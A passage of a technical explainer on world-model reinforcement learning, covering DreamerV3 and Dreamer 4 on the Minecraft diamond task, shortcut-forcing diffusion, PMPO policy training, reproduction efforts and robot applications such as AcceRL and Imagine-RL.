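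With a new schedule, the total number of passes also no longer depends on how many frames are denoised together. There can even be fewer passes than frames, which is impossible when each frame needs at least one pass of its own.

Halving the number of denoising passes cut the training time from about 27 hours to 19, and the agent played about as well as before. Training time fell by only 30% because the agent also has to train its networks and play the real game. If denoising time is proportional to the number of passes, denoising took about 16 of the original 27 hours and everything else took 11. Halving the passes again would save only about four more hours, so further large savings would have to come from the rest of the training loop.

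## Longer tasks, recorded data and robots

Experienced Minecraft players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to obtain a diamond. DreamerV3 learned a simplified version of this task by playing the game, and Dreamer 4 learned a different version from recordings of people playing. Learning from recordings is especially useful in robotics, because a half-trained robot can do damage while it practises.

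### The diamond task

DreamerV3's Minecraft task has 12 milestones, and every episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world made of blocks. The agent collects a log, turns it into planks and sticks, builds a crafting table and makes a wooden pickaxe. With this pickaxe it can mine cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the furnace smelts into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which can mine a diamond. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it obtains each item in an episode, so the total for a perfect episode is about 12. Its reward also falls by 0.01 for each heart of health it loses and rises by 0.01 for each heart it recovers. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes at 20 steps a second.

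These rewards are sparse, and the agent has to discover how many of each item it needs to make the next one. Without the earlier milestones, the task would be nearly impossible, because with DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, a reward 24,000 steps away counts for about 5 × 10⁻³² of an immediate one. The diamond alone would give the agent almost no incentive to chop down its first tree.

Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier to control:

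- **Crafting.** DreamerV3 chooses from 25 actions, which include commands that craft or equip an item directly. A human player has to do this with the mouse in the game's menus.
- **Breaking blocks.** A player normally holds down the mouse button for up to hundreds of steps to break a block. A policy that picks among 25 actions at random would hold it for 400 steps in a row with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. In DreamerV3's version, blocks break within a few steps.

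The agent sees a 64 × 64 image and receives its inventory, health and hunger as numbers, so it doesn't have to read them from the screen.

### DreamerV3's result

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 ten times with its default settings, and the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in every run. However, at the end of training, the agents found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

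The two figures are compatible because a run of 100 million steps contains at least 2,777 episodes. Even if only one episode in 1,000 succeeded, a run would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one diamond. Together, the figures show that DreamerV3 can discover the whole sequence leading to a diamond without human examples, but seldom completes it in a new world.

DreamerV3 earned an average reward of 9.1 per episode, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. Some of the model-free agents (IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO) made an iron pickaxe, the last milestone before the diamond, but none found a diamond in any run. Hafner and colleagues had tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft, so DreamerV3 did not have an advantage in tuning over them.

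At 20 steps a second, 100 million steps equal 1,389 hours of play, or 58 days. The DreamerV3 paper gives about 100 days, which is inconsistent with the step rate it reports. Training took nine days on one GPU, with 64 copies of the game running in parallel.

DreamerV3 does not find diamonds with much less experience. *Embodied Graph* (2026) introduces a world model that represents relations between objects. It compares an agent that uses this model with DreamerV3 and other agents on a budget of 5 million, presumably steps, and only the new agent found diamonds.

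### VPT: learning from people first

OpenAI's VPT (video pretraining) obtained diamonds before DreamerV3, but it relied on human play. OpenAI paid contractors to play for about 2,500 hours and used recordings of their mouse and keyboard actions to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from successive frames which action the player took between them. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, this network then labelled a large collection of online videos that had no record of the players' actions.

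VPT learned from 270,000 hours of these videos by behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions of the people in the data. It then trained in the game for 194,000 hours. Human examples help with sparse rewards because people plan ahead, for instance by carrying a crafting table they will need later.

VPT trained on 720 GPUs for nine days, while DreamerV3 used one GPU for the same time. This 720-fold difference overstates DreamerV3's advantage, because VPT had the harder task of crafting items with the mouse and breaking blocks at normal speed. Nobody has shown that DreamerV3 would find diamonds with VPT's controls.

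### Dreamer 4: compressing the video

Dreamer 4 uses VPT's controls and learns only from the contractors' recordings. Hafner and colleagues replaced the RSSM with a much larger model, with 400 million parameters for compressing frames and 1.6 billion for predicting them. They trained it on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips, whereas DreamerV3 needed only one GPU.

The compression network is a Transformer that slightly pads each 360 × 640 frame and splits it into 960 square patches. It produces 512 vectors of 16 numbers each, which the model regroups into 256 vectors of 32. Hafner and colleagues call this network a tokenizer, although its output is continuous, unlike IRIS's tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. The original Dreamer also used continuous codes, but DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 used categorical ones.

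The code has 8,192 numbers, and the frame has about 84 times as many colour values. The network learns by reconstructing frames, with a loss that combines squared pixel error and a comparison of image features. Training also hides a random share of the patches, from none to 90%, so the network has to infer them from the rest. Hafner and colleagues found that hiding patches made objects in the generated videos more consistent in space.

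After this stage the compression network stays fixed, and a second Transformer learns to predict the codes. It receives the codes and actions of up to 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play. Comparing all 192 × 256 = 49,152 vectors with each other would take about 2.4 billion comparisons per layer. Dreamer 4 instead uses separate layers for space and time:

- A space layer compares the vectors within each frame, which takes 192 × 256², or about 13 million comparisons.
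- A time layer compares each vector with those at the same position in other frames, which takes 256 × 192², or about 9 million. Only every fourth layer is of this type.

### Shortcut forcing

Dreamer 4 generates each frame's code by removing noise, as diffusion models do. It uses a training objective called shortcut forcing to cut the usual 64 or more passes through the network to four:

1. **Add noise.** For each frame, training mixes the real code z₁ with random noise z₀ to give z = (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁. The signal level τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean code. Each frame gets its own τ, so every frame is both an exercise in removing noise and context for later frames.
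2. **Predict the clean code.** The network receives the noisy codes, the actions, the signal levels and a step size d, which tells it how far to move towards the clean code in one pass. It outputs an estimate ẑ of that code. The direction of movement is then v = (ẑ − z) / (1 − τ), and a step changes z by v × d.
3. **Learn small steps from data.** At the smallest step size, the loss is the squared difference between ẑ and the real code.
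4. **Learn large steps from smaller ones.** At larger step sizes, the network first takes two steps of half the size. The average of their directions becomes the target for the single large step, with gradients stopped at the target.

For example, suppose one number in the code is 0.2 and d is 1/4. The first half-step has direction 1.0 and moves the number to 0.2 + 1.0/8 = 0.325. The second has direction 0.6 and moves it to 0.325 + 0.6/8 = 0.4. The average direction is 0.8, and a single full step in that direction also gives 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4. The network can therefore learn to reach the same point in one pass instead of two, then use that larger step to learn a step twice as large.

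Earlier shortcut models predicted the direction rather than the clean code. Hafner and colleagues found that this led to small errors in fine detail, which built up over long videos. Predicting the clean code works better, perhaps because clean codes have more structure to learn. Hafner's team also weights each loss by 0.9τ + 0.1, so that low signal levels count for less. At those levels the input contains little information, and the network can do little better than predict an average.

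In imagination, the model generates one frame at a time, using four passes for each. It adds a little noise to the earlier frames, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in its own output.

### Which changes made the model faster and better

Hafner and colleagues started with a plain diffusion Transformer and added their changes one after another. They trained each version for 48 hours and used Fréchet video distance (FVD) to measure how much the overall statistics of its videos differed from those of real ones. A lower FVD is better. The speeds are for one H100 GPU.

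| Version, with all earlier changes | Frames a second | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion Transformer, 64 passes per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 passes per frame | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
| Predicting clean codes and computing the loss on them | 9.1 | 151 |
| Greater weight for high signal levels | 9.1 | 102 |
| Alternating short and long training sequences | 9.1 | 80 |
| Attention over time in every fourth layer only | 18.9 | 70 |
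| Cheaper attention and extra memory vectors | 28.9 | 91 |
| 256 vectors per frame instead of 64 | 21.4 | 57 |

Shortcut training recovers nearly all the quality lost by cutting the passes from 64 to 4. Most of the improvement over the original model comes from the later changes to the loss. Each change builds on the previous ones, so the size of its effect may depend on the order. But a separate test supports predicting clean codes, which gave the complete model an FVD of 57, compared with 124 when it predicted directions.

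Hafner and colleagues computed FVD on 16-frame clips, which last 0.8 seconds, so a model could score well even if a house changed shape whenever the player looked away. They therefore also asked a person to play inside the model and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall, rowing a boat and using a furnace.

| World model | Memory | Frames a second | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 s | 44 | 0 of 16 |
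| Oasis (small) | 1.6 s | 20 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | 1.6 s | about 5 | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 s | 21 | 14 of 16 |

The large Oasis model failed at building because it added large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 usually followed the player's actions, although inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. It runs at 21 frames a second, just fast enough to keep up with the real game's 20. Its memory is six times as long as that of Oasis but still far shorter than a 20-minute search for diamonds.

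### Learning what actions do from a little labelled video

Most internet videos have no record of the actions behind them. VPT predicts the missing actions, whereas Dreamer 4's world model can train without them. It replaces the missing action input with a learned placeholder, so it learns what can happen next in general. It then learns which action leads to which outcome from videos with recorded actions.

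To find out how many action labels this takes, Hafner and colleagues trained models on all 2,541 hours of video but gave them actions for only part of it. They scored 16-frame predictions on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of a model trained with no actions and 100% is the accuracy of one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53% by a measure of pixel error and 75% by a measure of image structure. With 100 hours, it reached 85% and 100% on the same measures.

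In another test, the model received actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. Its training data for the game's two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, was video without actions. It still reached 76% and 80% there, even though these dimensions look very different from the Overworld and contain different blocks.

These are strong results for prediction within one game, where the same keys do the same things everywhere. They don't yet show that a policy can learn well in a model with so few action labels, because the agent that found diamonds had action labels for the whole dataset.

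### Training a policy without playing

The finished world model becomes an agent in two further stages. First, Hafner and colleagues add inputs that name one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe, and train two small networks on top of the Transformer. One learns by behaviour cloning to choose the recorded actions, and the other to predict whether the task has succeeded. Both also predict the next eight steps.

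In the second stage, the policy practises in imagination. The Transformer stays frozen, and only the policy and a new critic train. Rollouts start from recorded situations, and the critic learns from lambda-returns as in DreamerV3. For the policy, Dreamer 4 replaces REINFORCE with a method called PMPO, which minimises

L = ½ × average of ln π(a | s) over D⁻ − ½ × average of ln π(a | s) over D⁺ + 0.3 × average of KL[ π ‖ π_prior ]

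D⁺ contains the imagined steps whose advantage was zero or positive, and D⁻ those with a negative advantage. Training makes the actions in D⁺ more likely and those in D⁻ less likely. It uses only the sign of the advantage, so a task with large returns can't outweigh one with small returns, and the agent no longer needs return normalisation.

Model errors are harder to correct in Dreamer 4 because it learns only from recordings, whereas the earlier agents collect new data from real play that exposes such errors. If Dreamer 4's model wrongly predicts that an odd movement produces iron, the policy may practise that movement more and more without any evidence to contradict the prediction. Recordings of competent players also contain few of the mistakes that a learning policy makes.

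The last term of the loss is the main protection against this. The prior is a frozen copy of the policy after behaviour cloning, so the term penalises the policy for choosing actions that people in the recordings rarely took, and leaves it freer to choose among common ones. Suppose the policy raises the probability of one action to 50% and scales down the others proportionally. The divergence is 0.22 nats if the prior gave that action a probability of 20%, and 2.8 nats, about 12 times as much, if the prior gave it 0.1%.

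Dreamer 4 also guards against a world model that predicts success too often. Half of the training data in the first stage comes from recordings in which the player completed a task. The policy learns from these, but the world model learns to predict the game only from the other half, which Hafner and colleagues sample evenly. Otherwise it might learn that attempts nearly always succeed. For a similar reason, the part of the Transformer that predicts the game has no access to the current task, so telling the agent to mine iron can't make the model predict that iron will appear.

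These measures keep the policy near the data, but they can't show whether the model is accurate in a particular situation. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future work add a small amount of corrective experience from the real game.

### Diamonds from recordings

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which it obtained an item:

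| Agent | Stick | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, behaviour cloning only | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Behaviour cloning from scratch | 95.0 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Behaviour cloning from Gemma 3 | 97.7 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Behaviour cloning from Dreamer 4's world model | 98.9 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in imagination | 98.7 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

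Gemma 3 is a Google model trained on text and images with far more data and compute than the others. Starting from Dreamer 4's world model still gave better results than starting from Gemma 3, which suggests that a network learns things useful for acting by predicting video.

The diamond rate of 0.7% is based on seven successful episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The iron pickaxe results are firmer evidence that practice in imagination helps. Practice raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0%. In successful episodes, it also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

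Starting the policy from the world model instead of from scratch raised the rate of obtaining an iron pickaxe by 16 percentage points, more than the 12 points gained from practice in imagination. Part of the 16-point gain may come from extra data, since the world model trained on all the recordings, while the policy that started from scratch trained only on those relevant to the tasks.

Instructions made an even larger difference. During testing, Dreamer 4 follows a fixed list of 25 instructions, such as mining 10 logs, crafting 20 planks and placing a crafting table. Without task inputs, behaviour cloning from the world model obtained an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes instead of 16.9%. VPT had no such list, so the fairest comparison is with the agent cloned from scratch without task inputs, which made a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of episodes. VPT made none, despite training on about 100 times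 as much video.

### Why 0.4% and 0.7% are not on one scale

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training experience | 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,500 hours of human recordings |
| Observations | 64 × 64 images, inventory and health as numbers | 360 × 640 images only |
| Controls | 25 actions, with direct crafting commands | Mouse and keyboard |
| Breaking blocks | Within a few steps | Normal speed |
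| Longest episode | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Order of subtasks | Discovered from milestone rewards | Given as a list of instructions |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 has much harder controls and can't learn from its own mistakes, but it has human examples, more time per episode and a plan to follow, which DreamerV3 has to discover. The two rates therefore don't show that Dreamer 4 is better at finding diamonds. DreamerV3's result is about exploration from sparse rewards, and Dreamer 4's is about how much an agent can learn from recordings.

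Collecting diamonds is no longer the hardest thing AI systems have done in Minecraft. In Scientific American (2025), the computer scientist Jeff Clune named killing the Ender Dragon as the bigger target. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that general-purpose models have beaten the game, and mentions a separate project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon using 37 high-level tools. Such tools can handle much of the movement and aiming that Dreamer has to learn from images, so these successes don't show how well an agent can learn low-level control in a world model.

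### Attempts to reproduce Dreamer 4

Hafner and colleagues did not release Dreamer 4's code, according to *Building World Model from Scratch*, a developer's account of rebuilding the model. The most substantial reproduction seems to be OpenDreamer, which a small team backed by the company Reactor released in July 2026. The software agency Noqta reports in *OpenDreamer* (2026) that the release includes the compression network and a 1.6-billion-parameter prediction model for Minecraft, but not yet the policy training.

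The OpenDreamer team also predicts clean codes, but computes the loss on the direction of movement, whereas Hafner and colleagues got better results by computing it on the codes. The OpenDreamer team switched from LaProp, the optimiser DreamerV3 uses, to Muon because they found LaProp prone to sudden jumps in the loss. Comparing the two optimisers took about 400 hours of GPU time, which shows how much computation even small design decisions require at this scale.

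Two smaller projects apply the method to simulated control. *Dreamer 4 in PyTorch* adapts the world model to continuous actions but is incomplete by its own description. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* includes policy training in imagination, but its published models cover only one task, catching a ball in a cup. None of these projects has repeated the diamond result. There seems to be no Dreamer 5 so far, and variants such as Hauri and Zenke's build on DreamerV3.

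### Robots

DayDreamer, by Philipp Wu, Alejandro Escontrela, Hafner and colleagues, applied Dreamer to physical robots before DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 appeared. Hafner and colleagues later trained Dreamer 4's world model on 180 hours of robot-arm video, and people could steer the imagined arm to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. This shows that the model can respond to actions in real-world scenes, but Hafner and colleagues did not train a robot policy in it, and Dreamer 4 has not controlled a robot.

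Much of the recent work starts with a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. VLAs learn mainly by imitation, and practice in a world model can improve them without wearing out a robot. *DreamFormer* (2026) closely resembles the earlier Dreamers. Its world model has 60 million parameters, represents the views from two cameras with 64 categorical variables of 32 classes each, and generates 32-step rollouts without producing images.

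Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AcceRL*, chose a world model that generates images instead. A Dreamer policy depends on the internal state of its own world model, whereas any VLA can read an image, so developers can exchange either part. The rollouts start from real frames and last only a fixed, short number of steps, to limit compounding error. A second network estimates the probability p that the task has succeeded, and the reward for a step is the change in p:

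reward = p(next frame) − p(current frame)

If p goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.4 and finally to 0.9, the rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. Their sum is 0.7, the difference between the last value and the first. Without discounting, a mistaken estimate in the middle of a rollout therefore cancels out, and the policy can gain extra reward only from a mistake at the end.

On one set of simulated robot tasks, AcceRL learned from up to 200 times less new experience than a model-free version, not counting the 1,000 recorded trajectories used to train the world model beforehand. Unlike Dreamer 4, AcceRL keeps updating its world model with new data from the environment, so it can correct errors that its policy exposes. It has not been tested on a physical robot, where a wrong prediction about contact or friction could matter more.

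*Imagine-RL* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports results from real robots, although its policy does not practise on imagined rollouts. The method keeps the vision-language-action model (VLA) frozen and trains a small network to choose the random noise from which the VLA generates movements. For each candidate movement, a world model predicts compact versions of the next ten camera and motor-torque readings, which cover a third of a second. The critic uses these predictions to judge the movement, and gives them less weight if the model's recent predictions were wrong.

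Hu and colleagues tested this on four tasks: plugging in a socket, pressing a button, plugging in a USB connector and putting a peg in a hole. They ran each method 50 times per task. With 100 training trajectories per task, Imagine-RL's average success rate was 23.6% higher than that of DSRL, a similar method without a world model, and 60% higher than that of the original VLA. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to about 62% would count as 23.6%.

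The comparison with DSRL is fairly well matched, because both methods used the same VLA and the same amount of practice. But Imagine-RL's critic also receives past torque readings, which help to detect contact even without prediction, so the world model may not explain all of the improvement. Hu and colleagues also describe systems that do train VLAs on imagined experience, including WMPO, RISE and GigaBrain-0.5M*. A direct test of learning in imagination would compare one of these with the same VLA on a physical robot, giving both the same sensors and the same amount of real practice.
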